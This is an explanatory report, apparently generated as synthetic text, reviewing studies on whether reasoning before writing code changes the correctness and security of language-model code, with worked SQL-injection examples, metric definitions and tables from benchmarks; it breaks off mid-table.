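# Does reasoning before writing code trade security for correctness in language models?

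## What a tradeoff between correctness and security would mean

Reasoning through a problem in text before writing code usually makes a language model's code more likely to work. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes the code more resistant to attack. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and some arises because different studies use the word "tradeoff" for different quantities.

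### One lookup, written twice

A website keeps a table of its users, and a programmer asks a model for a function that takes a user name and returns that person's email address. One way to write it in Python is to join the name onto the text of a database query:

```
cursor.execute("SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

Another way leaves a placeholder in the query and hands the name over separately:

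```
cursor.execute("SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both versions pass a test that looks up "alice" and compares the result with her address. They behave differently when a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` in the name field. In the joined version, those characters become part of the query and make its condition true for every row, so the function can return every address in the table. In the placeholder version, the database searches for a user with that exact name and finds nobody. This attack is called SQL injection, after the query language, SQL. The placeholder version is a parameterised query, the standard defence, and GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) gives nearly the same lookup in Java as its recommended solution.

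The programmer asked for an email address and mentioned none of this. Security is a secondary requirement, a property code should have while doing its main job. People seldom write it down, because they take it for granted or never thought of it, and ordinary use rarely reveals that it is missing. The joined version is an exception because it would break for a user called O'Brien, so a functional test that happened to include an apostrophe would catch the flaw. Researchers call an explicit request for secure code a security reminder, and adding one gives the model a different task.

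The same pattern holds for current models on much larger jobs. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, with specifications that don't mention security. Six leading models produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that both worked and resisted the attack on only 16.4% to 25.1%. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports archives of settings files. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a bug they exposed, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded files with a library's default loader, which creates whatever program objects a file specifies. Two other models used the same library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

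### What each kind of test misses

Functional correctness means the code does what the task asked. Researchers usually infer it from functional tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test suite covers only the inputs somebody thought of, so *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) describes passing code as "functionally plausible" rather than correct.

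Code can also fail functional tests because it is more secure. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was given explicit security requirements and then failed six tasks it had passed without them. In four of the six, the code was stricter than the task required. One application, for example, rejected passwords shorter than eight characters, while the test tried to register with "pass1". Test scores alone would make these four failures look like a tradeoff between correctness and security.

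A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make the code do something its owner did not intend. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the standard catalogue of types of flaw, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), in which SQL injection is *CWE-89*. MITRE describes the entries as weaknesses "that can become vulnerabilities". Joining strings into a query is a weakness wherever it happens, and in the lookup it becomes a vulnerability once an outsider can supply the name.

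A security test runs an attack against the code and checks that it fails. For the lookup, it would submit the hostile name and confirm that no addresses come back. A successful attack proves that the code has a flaw, but a failed one doesn't prove that the code is secure, because an attack that nobody tried might still succeed. For this reason *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), which attacks complete web applications, describes its result as an upper bound on security. Broken code can also pass. When Wu and colleagues ran an empty submission through 762 candidate tasks, their controls failed to catch it on eight, mostly because the service could not start and so there was nothing to attack. They dropped the affected scenarios.

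Static analysis searches code for flaws without running it. In principle, it can consider every path through a program, including paths that no test exercises, and it doesn't require a working program to attack. In practice, the tools look for known patterns. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, checked about forty generated programs by hand and found 21 vulnerable. CodeQL, the analyser used in much of the earlier research, missed 19 of those 21, while two other tools, Bandit and Bearer, missed 18 and 12. Language models used as judges made the opposite error of flagging secure programs, and one flagged every program in the sample. The tools can also disagree about the same code. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*, show a short function that unpacks a login token from an untrusted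 source, which can let an attacker run arbitrary code. Bandit flags the function, but CodeQL does not.

If reasoning leads a model to write longer programs, a study that counts security warnings per program may report a decline in security even when warnings per line have not increased. *CodeAssay* (2026) found a similar effect with style violations. A security-focused prompt made programs longer but barely changed the number of violations per line, so a raw count would have shown a decline in style quality that was mostly due to length.

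### Three things called reasoning

Prompted chain of thought means adding an instruction to the prompt to think step by step before answering. This doesn't change the model, and anyone can do it. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) treats it as one of several prompt styles.

A reasoning model is trained to write out a long line of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its answer, whether or not the user asks for it. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models, 22 of which reason before answering. Reasoning traces can be too long for the limits set in older experiments. The benchmark in *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) originally allowed 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, per answer, and Santos de Moura and colleagues had to raise the limit to 65,536 for most of their models.

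Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a reasoning model thinks before it answers. Wu and colleagues ran every model at the highest level available, so their scores cover only that level.

These switches work independently. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (2026), a study of code that describes computer hardware, turned off the built-in reasoning of five models and separately gave them a "self-think" prompt. The results under that prompt are about prompting, even though the models were also trained to reason. A finding about one switch is weak evidence about the others, because an instruction changes the text a model responds to, training changes the model itself, and effort changes how much the model writes.

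### The arithmetic

Suppose a model produces N outputs, of which W work and B both work and are secure. The functional rate is W/N. The conditional security rate is B/W, the share of working outputs that are secure. The joint rate is B/N, the share of all outputs that are both. Since W cancels,

**joint rate = functional rate × conditional security rate.**

Subtracting the joint rate from the functional rate gives the working-but-insecure rate, the share of all outputs that work but contain a vulnerability.

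The following numbers are invented, to show how these quantities can move in different directions.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Outputs that work | 60 | 80 |
| Outputs that work and are secure | 45 | 56 |
| Outputs that work and are insecure | 15 | 24 |
| Joint rate | 45% | 56% |
| Conditional security rate | 75% | 70% |

The joint rate rises because the functional rate grows by a third while the conditional rate shrinks by only a fifteenth. With 80 working outputs, reasoning would reduce the number of working and secure programs only if the conditional rate fell below 56.25%. The number of working but insecure outputs increases much more easily. Even if the conditional rate had stayed at 75%, that number would have risen from 15 to 20, and it would have fallen below 15 only if the conditional rate had risen above 81.25%.

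A lower conditional rate does not show that any program got worse. Suppose the model with reasoning solves the original 60 tasks exactly as before, 45 of them securely, and solves 20 more, 11 of them (55%) securely. The conditional rate falls from 75% to 70%, even though the original solutions are unchanged. This could happen if the extra tasks are harder and offer more places to go wrong. Comparing security only on tasks solved both with and without reasoning avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues make the same kind of comparison across models, using the 271 tasks on which all six produced working code, and find that the ordering hardly changes. Kimi-K3 has the lowest conditional rate both on all the tasks it solved (18.0%) and on the shared tasks (17.3%).

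In their results, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have the same conditional security rate, 24.5%. GLM-5.3 writes working code on 87.1% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 73.6%, so their joint rates are 21.3% and 18.0%. The difference in joint rates comes entirely from coding ability. Ren (2026), in *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation*, argues for dividing by working outputs mainly because dividing by all outputs mixes changes in general ability with changes in security. Ren also rightly advises against reporting the conditional rate alone, because a model that rarely produces working code can score well on it.

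The identity is exact only for pooled counts, but some studies average the conditional rate across tasks. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which proposed both the joint and the conditional measure in the form that much of the field uses, computes the conditional rate for each task and enters zero for any task with no working output. *SEEK* (2026) and *DeepGuard* (2026) do the same. These zeros can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a model produces ten outputs for each of two tasks. Without reasoning, all ten outputs for the first task work and eight are secure, while none work for the second. With reasoning, the first task's results are unchanged, and all ten outputs for the second task work, of which five are secure. The pooled conditional rate falls from 80% to 65%, while the average across tasks rises from 40% to 65%.

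### Four claims under one word

The strongest claim is that reasoning lowers the joint rate, the share of programs that both work and are secure. This claim is false in the invented example. If it held for real models, a user who wanted secure, working code would do better to turn reasoning off.

A weaker claim is that reasoning lowers the share of working programs that are secure, as it does in the example. This conditional rate is the figure that matters to a developer who runs the functional tests and keeps only the programs that pass, because the extra failures of the model without reasoning take up time but carry no risk.

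A tradeoff could instead mean that reasoning produces more programs that work but are insecure. This also happens in the example, and it matters to whoever must defend the software, because code usually has to work before it reaches users. But the number of such programs is a misleading measure of a model, since a model can have fewer of them because more of its programs fail. In the results of Wu and colleagues, this is largely why DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the fewest, 250 of 450 outputs, compared with 297 for Claude Fable 5, the model with the highest joint rate.

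Finally, "tradeoff" can describe a gap that persists because correctness improves as fast as security does, or faster. Santos de Moura and colleagues measure the distance between the functional rate and the joint rate, which for a single attempt equals the working-but-insecure rate. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's functional rate on the CWEval tasks rose from 0.69 to 0.94. The joint rate rose by about as much, from 0.38 to roughly 0.66, and the gap barely moved, ending at 0.28. Dividing one rate by the other puts the conditional security rate at about 55% for the older model and 70% for the newer. So security improved by both of the measures that could have shown a loss, and the gap stayed open all the same. Calling that a tradeoff stretches the word, since nobody gave anything up. (The newer model reasons and the older one does not, but two years of other changes separate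 them, so the comparison cannot isolate reasoning.)

### Why both scores must come from the same programs

For years, researchers measured whether code works on one set of tasks and whether it is secure on another. Some widely cited tests still measure only one of the two. Those of the security company Veracode, for example, do not check whether the code works. Separate scores are not enough to determine the quantities above. If 80% of a model's outputs work and 70% of the same outputs are secure, the share that are both could be anything from 50% to 70%. If the two figures come from different tasks, even those bounds do not apply.

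Peng and colleagues built CWEval to address this problem. It has 119 small tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 CWE types. Each task involves an operation that can be done securely or insecurely, such as opening a file or redirecting a browser to an address that a user supplied, and the description gives no hint about security. The functional part is deliberately easy, so that a failure is less likely to reflect a model's inability to follow the task. Every task has functional tests and security tests. The security tests run the code and check its behavior, such as whether data in a database stays intact, whether the program finishes in reasonable time, or whether it reads memory outside its bounds. Each task also has two reference solutions. One passes all the tests, which proves that the task can be solved securely. The other passes the functional tests but fails the security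 tests, which proves that working code can still be open to attack.

Testing functionality and security on the same tasks exposed a loss that separate benchmarks had missed. SafeCoder is a method that trains a model further on secure and insecure examples. When its developers evaluated it on separate benchmarks, it made CodeLlama-7B much more secure with no loss of functionality. On CWEval, Peng and colleagues found that it halved the same model's functional rate, from 30.8% to 15.4%, and lowered its joint rate from 13.8% to 7.4%. The conditional rate, calculated from those figures, rose slightly, from about 45% to 48%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code. Algorithm puzzles rarely require such code, so a benchmark made of them would not detect the avoidance, and a benchmark that tests only security would score it as an improvement.

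Other studies also found that code can score well on security without working correctly. Fu and colleagues re-examined SVEN, another training method, which scored 71.9% on its developers' security measure. Only 29.1% of its outputs were both secure and correct, three percentage points more than the same model achieved without SVEN. Dai and colleagues examined cases in which a security method had turned a working but vulnerable program into a secure but broken one. In 92% of the 63 cases involving the method PromSec, it had made the program "secure" by removing the vulnerable lines altogether.

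These methods give up some correctness to gain security, whereas people suspect reasoning of doing the reverse, but the measurement problem is the same. A study that relied on programming contests for evidence of better function and on a scanner for evidence of security could not show whether the insecure programs were the ones that worked.

Each CWEval task is to write a single function, whereas real code has to fit into a larger project. Several CWE types have only one or two tasks, so a result for one of those types may reflect the quirks of a single task. The benchmark also predates most of the models that researchers now test on it, so some of those models may have been trained on its tasks.

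## Experiments that tell a model to think step by step

To test prompted chain of thought, an experimenter gives a model the same tasks with and without a line such as "Let's think step by step" and compares the programs. Any difference comes from the prompt or from chance. In security research, however, the two prompts often differ in other ways too. Some experimenters asked for secure code only in the step-by-step prompt, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of that request.

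### Asking for steps and for security at once

*Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of prompting techniques on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model wrote Python programs for 150 tasks in which a careless solution is likely to contain a flaw, such as running a system command that includes a user's input. The researchers read the programs to check that they were complete and did what the task described, then scanned the valid ones with Bandit. GPT-3 produced 0.595 weaknesses per program with a plain request for code and 0.452 with the step-by-step prompt, about a quarter fewer.

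But the plain prompt asked for "Python code", while the step-by-step prompt asked for "secure Python code", told the model to think step by step, and then asked for the "final secure Python implementation". The fair control is a third prompt, which asked for secure code without telling the model to think step by step.

| Weaknesses per valid program | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.756 |
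| Request for secure code | 0.487 | 0.476 | 0.662 |
| Request for secure code, step by step | 0.452 | 0.464 | 0.547 |
| Request for secure code, then criticise and revise | 0.448 | 0.420 | 0.265 |

For the two older models, most of the drop came from the word "secure", which accounts for 0.108 of GPT-3's total drop of 0.143 and 0.110 of GPT-3.5's drop of 0.122. GPT-4 was the only model for which the request for steps added more to the drop than the word did. When Tony and colleagues compared weaknesses per line of code, they found no significant difference between the second and third rows for any of the models. By that measure, GPT-4 did equally well with and without the steps, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with them.

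GPT-4's improvement is also due to a single flaw. Flask, a popular tool for building websites in Python, has a debug mode that can let a visitor run code on the server, and Bandit flags every program that turns it on. GPT-4 turned it on 48 times when asked for secure code and 26 times when also asked for steps. That drop of 22 is larger than the drop of 18 in its total weaknesses, from 98 to 80. Weaknesses in system commands, which take more thought to fix than changing one setting, rose from 18 to 22.

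Criticising and revising did about as well as thinking step by step for GPT-3 and much better for GPT-4, where the difference was significant. The model writes a program, looks for security problems in it, and rewrites it, so it still reasons, but about security and after it has written a program. Tony and colleagues suggest that a task's functions break down naturally into steps, but that a general phrase may not be enough to get a requirement like security included in those steps. Their results fit that explanation, although they never tried the general phrase without the word "secure".

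The tasks are also flawed. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure Code Generation*, found that the 150 descriptions cover only 51 distinct problems, and that some tell the model which defence to use. One tells it to return −1 if an index is out of bounds. Counting weaknesses also gives a trivial warning the same weight as a serious vulnerability. When Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, added security wording to GPT-4o's prompts, high-severity findings fell from 20.8% to 13.6% while low-severity ones rose from 32% to 43.5%.

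Later work can obscure the double request. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) summarises the 2024 experiment as showing that every security-oriented prompt reduced vulnerabilities, and it lists chain of thought among the prompts tested. That description fits the template Tony and colleagues used, but a reader could easily take it as a finding about chain of thought in general.

*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, a newer and larger experiment, has the same problem. Ten models wrote Python from task descriptions at four levels of quality, from precise to vague and contradictory. The paper measures vulnerability rates among working programs only, which corresponds to one minus the conditional security rate. Averaged over the models, chain of thought lowered the vulnerability rate in 22 of 32 combinations of flaw group and description quality. With the most precise descriptions, the rate for injection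 and related flaws fell from 31.3% to 18.6%, but the rate for mishandled errors rose from 23.1% to 27.5%.

This is the best evidence that a chain-of-thought prompt can make working code more secure. But the researchers describe their chain of thought as a series of follow-up questions, and the questions in their example are about protecting inputs and preventing timing attacks. A programmer who knows to ask about timing attacks has already done part of the security work, so the result is little evidence of what happens when a programmer asks only for careful reasoning.

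### Correct principles, code that does not compile

Prompting a model to reason about security can also make its code less correct. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder for Rust programs that encrypt and decrypt data with one of two standard methods, AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. Both methods depend on a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key, because repetition can let an attacker forge messages. Rust's compiler rejects a program that calls a nonexistent library function or passes a function the wrong type of value.

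The researchers collected ten samples for every combination of three models, two methods and four prompts, 240 in all. The step-by-step prompt began with three short questions, including what the most critical security requirement was and how to generate keys and nonces securely, and ended with a request for the program. Only 4 of 60 programs compiled under this prompt (6.7%), compared with 21 of 60 (35.0%) under a plain request and 17 of 60 (28.3%) under a prompt with explicit security instructions that named the library functions to use.

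According to Elsayed and colleagues, 82.1% of the failed step-by-step programs called functions that do not exist, most often functions for generating a nonce. In their account, the model first states a correct principle, such as that every encryption needs a fresh nonce. It then builds a program from that principle instead of recalling a working pattern, and calls a function that ought to exist but does not. They add that the step-by-step programs were longer and more elaborate, which gave them more places to fail.

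The drop in compilation is large, but the statistical test overstates how certain it is, because the researchers treated all 60 samples per prompt as independent. They set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so repeated samples tended to succeed or fail together. All 20 of DeepSeek Coder's successes came from two combinations of method and prompt with ten samples each, so every program in those two must have compiled, and none in its other six. The 60 samples per prompt are therefore closer to six independent trials, one for each pairing of model and method, and ten of the plain prompt's 21 successes come from a single pairing.

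Some of the functions that Elsayed and colleagues describe as nonexistent may be real. They give `generate_nonce()` as an example, but their own security prompt tells models to use it, and all ten AES programs that GPT-4o wrote under that prompt compiled. One of the four step-by-step programs that compiled also calls it. In Rust, a program can use some functions only after importing the group they belong to, and without the import the compiler reports that it cannot find the function. Some of the failed programs may therefore have called real functions without the necessary import. They would still have failed to compile, but a model that could read the compiler's message might fix a missing import at once, whereas an invented function would take more repair.

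The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the reasoning made working code more secure, because only four step-by-step programs were left to examine. One of the four, by Gemini, generated a nonce properly but then used it for two encryptions, even though the prompt had asked about the most critical security requirement. Asking for reasoning about security therefore eliminated most of the working programs and produced no measurable improvement in security.

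### Reasoning without a request for security

Wang and colleagues made the comparison closest to this report's question while evaluating SecAwareCoder, their system that analyses threats before it writes code. The simpler baselines included an ordinary request and a chain-of-thought prompt, which asked for intermediate reasoning before the code and, as they describe it, did not mention security. They ran five models on 255 Python tasks covering 77 CWE types, with separate functional and security tests for each task.

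In the table, each cell gives the result without and then with the chain-of-thought prompt. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Passes functional tests (%) | Passes security tests (%) | Passes both (%) | Conditional security rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.3 → 45.5 | 25.1 → 27.5 | 22.4 → 23.9 | 48 → 53 |
| Qwen-Coder-Plus | 44.3 → 46.3 | 17.7 → 13.3 | 12.9 → 11.8 | 29 → 25 |
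| DeepSeek-Chat | 23.1 → 38.4 | 7.1 → 8.2 | 4.7 → 5.5 | 20 → 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.7 → 31.8 | 6.7 → 6.3 | 3.9 → 3.5 | 12 → 11 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 11.0 → 27.1 | 2.4 → 4.7 | 1.6 → 1.6 | 14 → 6 |

The joint rate barely changed for any model. The largest change was GPT-5's, from 57 tasks to 61, which could easily be chance with only one attempt per task. So these results don't support the strongest version of the tradeoff, in which the joint rate falls.

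Results for two of the models fit the weaker versions of the claim better. With the chain-of-thought prompt, DeepSeek-Chat wrote working code for 98 tasks, up from 59, but the number that were also secure rose only from 12 to 14. Its working but insecure programs therefore rose from 47 to 84. CodeLlama wrote 41 more working programs, but no more that were also secure. In both cases the prompt helped the model meet the task's stated requirements but did almost nothing for security, which the task didn't mention. Neither model necessarily became more careless, since the extra tasks may have been harder to solve securely. The published totals do not allow a comparison on the tasks solved both with and without the prompt.

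In at least one task, the functional score partly measures whether the model guessed the intended defence. The task supplies a function called `getPickleData` and imports Python's pickle library, and the only instruction is to return the deserialised data, meaning data rebuilt from its stored form. Loading untrusted pickle data can run an attacker's code, so the reference solution accepts only JSON, a safer format. Even the checks on ordinary inputs supply JSON, so a model that loaded pickle data, as the function's name suggests, would fail them. GPT-5 passed both sets of tests on only 3.5% of the tasks in this part of the benchmark, against 37.9% in the other part, where the descriptions are fuller. Much of the difficulty may come from guessing what the test writers wanted.

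Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-5 and Qwen-Coder-Plus to repair the 255 insecure programs. GPT-5 repaired 14 so that they passed every test without the chain-of-thought prompt, but only 4 with it. Qwen-Coder-Plus repaired 7 without the prompt and 8 with it. GPT-5 also passed the functional tests less often with the prompt, on 23.1% of tasks compared with 40.0% without it, so the harm went beyond leaving vulnerabilities unfixed.

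### When the prompt makes code worse

All of this assumes that a step-by-step prompt improves correctness, which depends on the model. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) placed a comment telling the model to think step by step above each problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. They compared base models, trained only to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests. They did not measure security.

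| Qwen2.5-Coder | Base: without → with the comment (%) | Change (points) | Tuned: without → with the comment (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 9.8 → 23.2 | +13.4 | 64.6 → 49.4 | −15.2 |
| 7 billion | 17.7 → 34.1 | +16.5 | 84.1 → 83.5 | −0.6 |
| 14 billion | 15.9 → 44.5 | +28.7 | 84.1 → 86.6 | +2.4 |

Tuning reversed the effect for the smallest model. At 7 billion parameters, the tuned model no longer had a measurable loss, and at 14 billion, its small gain was not significant. The pattern does not hold for every model family. Neither the base nor the tuned version of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B changed significantly, and the base version of CodeLlama 7B got worse.

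Part of the small tuned model's loss came from answers cut off at the 512-token limit that Ghoshal and colleagues set. With the comment, the share of answers cut off before a complete program rose from 1.2% to 9.1%, and none of those answers passed. The researchers estimate that this explains about a third of the loss. The rest came from answers that fit within the limit but were wrong.

It isn't clear that reasoning caused the base models' gains either. On the half of HumanEval set aside for testing, the smallest base model solved 4.9% of problems with no comment and 15.9% with the step-by-step comment. With a comment asking for type hints, which are labels for the kind of value each variable holds, it solved 22.0%. The step-by-step comment may have helped mainly by making the prompt look like the start of a well-documented program. For the small tuned model on the same problems, "Think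 step by step" gave the worst result of twelve prompt styles, but the similar instruction "Plan your solution before coding" did no harm.

The small tuned model's loss of correctness would cut its rate of correct and secure code by nearly a quarter, even if the share of its correct code that is secure stayed the same.

### From prompted reasoning to trained reasoning

Giving the same model two different prompts can show how an instruction affects it, provided both prompts treat security alike. A complete experiment would need four prompts: a plain request, a request for steps, a request for security, and a request for both. Tony and colleagues tested all but the request for steps alone. Wang and colleagues tested only the two that don't mention security. Researchers would need to test all four on the same tasks to tell whether thinking step by step makes a model act on a security reminder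 more reliably, or whether the effects of the two instructions simply add up.

A plain request for code is an uncertain baseline, because a model may reason without being told to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons of chain of thought with direct answers and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its direct answer. They then tested models on mathematics and logic rather than code. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from chain of thought on competition mathematics when the baseline prompt just asked for the answer alone, and 16.0 points when the researchers began the baseline answer themselves and cut the model off a few words later. A model asked only for code can still plan in its comments, so the same problem could hide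 an effect of reasoning on security in either direction.

The problem is worse for models trained to reason. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that models specialised in mathematical reasoning already write out their steps, so it is unclear whether a prompt asking for steps still helps them. GPT-5, the strongest model in the SecAwareCoder comparison, reasons by default. Unless the experimenters limited that reasoning, its two columns both show results with reasoning, slightly more in one than in the other, and the small differences between them are weak evidence of how GPT-5 would perform without any.

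Training can also change what the reasoning contains. A prompt relies on what the model has already learned, so a small model may only write a few sentences of explanation before the code it would have written anyway. Training a model to reach correct answers through long reasoning can teach it to check cases, find mistakes and start again. That might make it find more vulnerabilities, or make it focus more on whatever the functional tests reward. The prompting experiments cannot show which happens, because they do not vary the model's training. They also involve much less text. With the step-by-step comment, the small tuned model in the experiments of Ghoshal and colleagues wrote 339 tokens on average, including code, while current reasoning models can need limits of tens of thousands of tokens.

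A cleaner test would keep the prompt fixed and switch the model's built-in reasoning on and off, but Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer allow this. Even when a model has the switch, turning it off may not stop the model from reasoning in its answer. The researchers compared eight models that have the switch. In 11 of the 28 pairs, which model gained more from built-in reasoning depended on how the researchers obtained the direct answer.

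## The same model with reasoning switched on and off

Some reasoning models let users switch their built-in reasoning, which developers usually call thinking, on and off. Comparing the programs a model writes in each setting keeps the training and the prompt the same, so it is the closest available test of whether reasoning trades security for correctness. The test is still imperfect because, in two of the three main experiments of this kind, the researchers also raised the temperature, which makes output more random, when they turned thinking on. Most of the models tested date from 2025.

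### The source of the claim that thinking harms security

The claim that reasoning makes code less secure rests largely on *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *A.S.E* ran 26 models on 120 tasks and reported that direct answers consistently beat slow thinking at producing secure patches.

They built the tasks from 40 open-source projects, each with a publicly documented flaw. They cut out the flawed code and left a gap for the model to fill. Half of the gaps are 18 lines or shorter, and the longest is 415 lines. They made another 80 tasks by renaming variables and rearranging code, so that a model was less likely to have memorised them. Half the tasks are in PHP, a language common on websites. Every task involves one of four flaws: SQL injection, command injection (a visitor's text runs as a command on the server), cross-site scripting (a visitor's text runs as a program in someone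 else's browser) or path traversal (a visitor's text gives access to files outside the intended folder).

The model receives the file with the gap, a description of what the missing code should do, and related project files. It returns a patch, a list of lines to delete and insert at given positions. The quality score is the share of patches that fit into the project and pass syntax and static checks. The security score is the share of patches that reduce the number of vulnerabilities found by static analysis, using rules that experts wrote for each flaw. Every model attempted every task three times, for 360 attempts.

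Three of Anthropic's Claude models were tested with thinking off and on, and each cell in the table gives the two results in that order. The first two columns of scores are published, and the last is calculated from them.

| Model | Quality score | Security score | Security ÷ quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.58 → 89.85 | 46.72 → 44.65 | 51.0 → 49.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.37 → 76.81 | 34.78 → 34.10 | 37.7 → 44.4 |
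| Claude Opus 4 | 85.82 → 79.84 | 31.95 → 30.70 | 37.2 → 38.5 |

With thinking on, the security score fell in all three pairs, by between 0.7 and 2.1 points. But the score covers all attempts, and a patch that does not fit into the project counts as a security failure because it cannot remove a vulnerability. If unusable patches always scored zero, dividing security by quality gives the share of usable patches that were secure. Thinking lowered that share slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised it slightly for Opus 4 and raised it clearly for Sonnet 4.

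Lian and colleagues' chart comparing fast and slow thinking makes the security loss look larger than it is, because it plots an overall score that is 60% security, 30% quality and 10% stability (consistency across the three attempts). Sonnet 4 has the biggest drop on the chart, from 57.14 to 50.92. Of those 6.2 points, quality accounts for 4.7, stability for 1.1 and security for only 0.4.

In one of Sonnet 4's failures, for example, a website's search function joined the visitor's search term onto a database query, the same mistake as in the email lookup. With thinking on, Sonnet 4 replaced this with a parameterised query, which is the right defence. But its patch gave the wrong position in the file, so the tool that applies patches rejected it, and the attempt scored zero for security. DeepSeek-V3, a model that does not think before answering, wrote a patch that applied correctly but still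 joined the search term onto the query.

### What happened to the 360 patches

The conference version of the study, *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), breaks the attempts down by outcome, so readers can check the calculation without assuming anything about failed patches.

| Outcome (% of attempts, thinking off → on) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
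| Usable and secure | 43.9 → 43.3 | 32.5 → 33.6 | 30.3 → 30.3 |
| Usable but insecure | 47.8 → 46.4 | 60.6 → 44.2 | 56.4 → 50.3 |
| Patch did not fit | 3.1 → 4.2 | 3.6 → 17.5 | 10.6 → 11.9 |
| Failed the static check | 5.2 → 6.1 | 3.3 → 4.7 | 2.7 → 7.5 |

The first row means that, with thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two fewer secure patches out of 360, Sonnet 4 produced four more, and Opus 4 produced the same number. The experiment is less precise than even these small differences suggest, because the 360 attempts are repeated tries at variations on 40 projects.

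These shares are slightly lower than the published security scores, perhaps because the leaderboard gives each of the four flaws equal weight. They also show no decline with thinking, whereas the division had left one. The secure share of usable patches rose from 47.9% without thinking to 48.3% with it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 34.9% to 43.2% for Sonnet 4, and from 34.9% to 37.6% for Opus 4.

Sonnet 4's rise may not mean that it wrote safer code. Thinking reduced its usable but insecure patches by 59, but also its usable patches overall by 55. The published totals are not enough to tell which of two explanations is right. Thinking may have fixed some flaws while spoiling the format of other patches, or the patches it made unusable may mostly have been ones that would have been insecure anyway.

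A usable patch is also not necessarily a working one. Nobody ran the code, so a patch that removed the search function could pass the syntax check and leave nothing for the security rule to flag. Earlier security methods scored well by deleting vulnerable lines in much the same way. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that their static rules cannot confirm that the code works. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about correctness. On its limited measure, all three models did worse with thinking on, so the results show no gain that would make this a tradeoff.

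The conference version makes a more cautious claim than the original. It says that slow thinking "can lead to" security regressions, limits the finding to the kind of task it studied, and warns that the finding may not hold for other model families. It also suggests three possible causes but doesn't test them. One is that thinking models write larger patches that restructure more code, which creates more chances to introduce a flaw. Larger patches might also be harder to fit into a file, which would help explain Sonnet 4's failures.

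### Other models on the same tasks

The chart of fast and slow thinking covers only the Claude models, but the leaderboard of Lian and colleagues includes a fourth pair, the original Qwen3-235B with thinking on and off. Unlike the Claude models, it did better with thinking on, which raised its security score from 3.34 to 9.42 and its quality score from 7.27 to 15.60. This is weak evidence in favour of thinking, since the model rarely produced a usable patch either way, but it shows that the losses were not universal even within this experiment.

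The largest gaps in the study are between the separate Thinking and Instruct versions of later Qwen3 models. At 235 billion parameters, the Instruct version scored 48.03 on security, the highest of any model tested, and 82.08 on quality. The Thinking version scored 24.51 on security and 46.89 on quality. At 30 billion parameters, the Thinking version again scored lower on both. Dividing security by quality, to compare only usable patches, puts the Thinking version about six points behind at both sizes. At 4 billion, it scored slightly higher on security. These gaps matter to someone choosing between the versions, but because the versions are separate models, the gaps do not show what switching on reasoning in a single model would do.

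### Running the programs

To test correctness more strongly, researchers need programs they can run. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) assembled 792 coding requests in six programming languages, covering 27 CWE types. They took the requests from two existing benchmarks: SecCodePLT, which sorts its tasks by type of flaw, and BaxBench, by Vero and colleagues, which consists of complete web applications. They ran both functional and security tests on each program. The published results include the joint rate and the working-but-insecure rate. Their sum is the functional rate, and dividing the joint rate by that sum gives the conditional security rate.

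Five models ran with thinking off and on. These are their results when they received each request in a single message, again with thinking off first.

| Model | Joint rate (%) | Working-but-insecure rate (%) | Functional rate (%) | Conditional security rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
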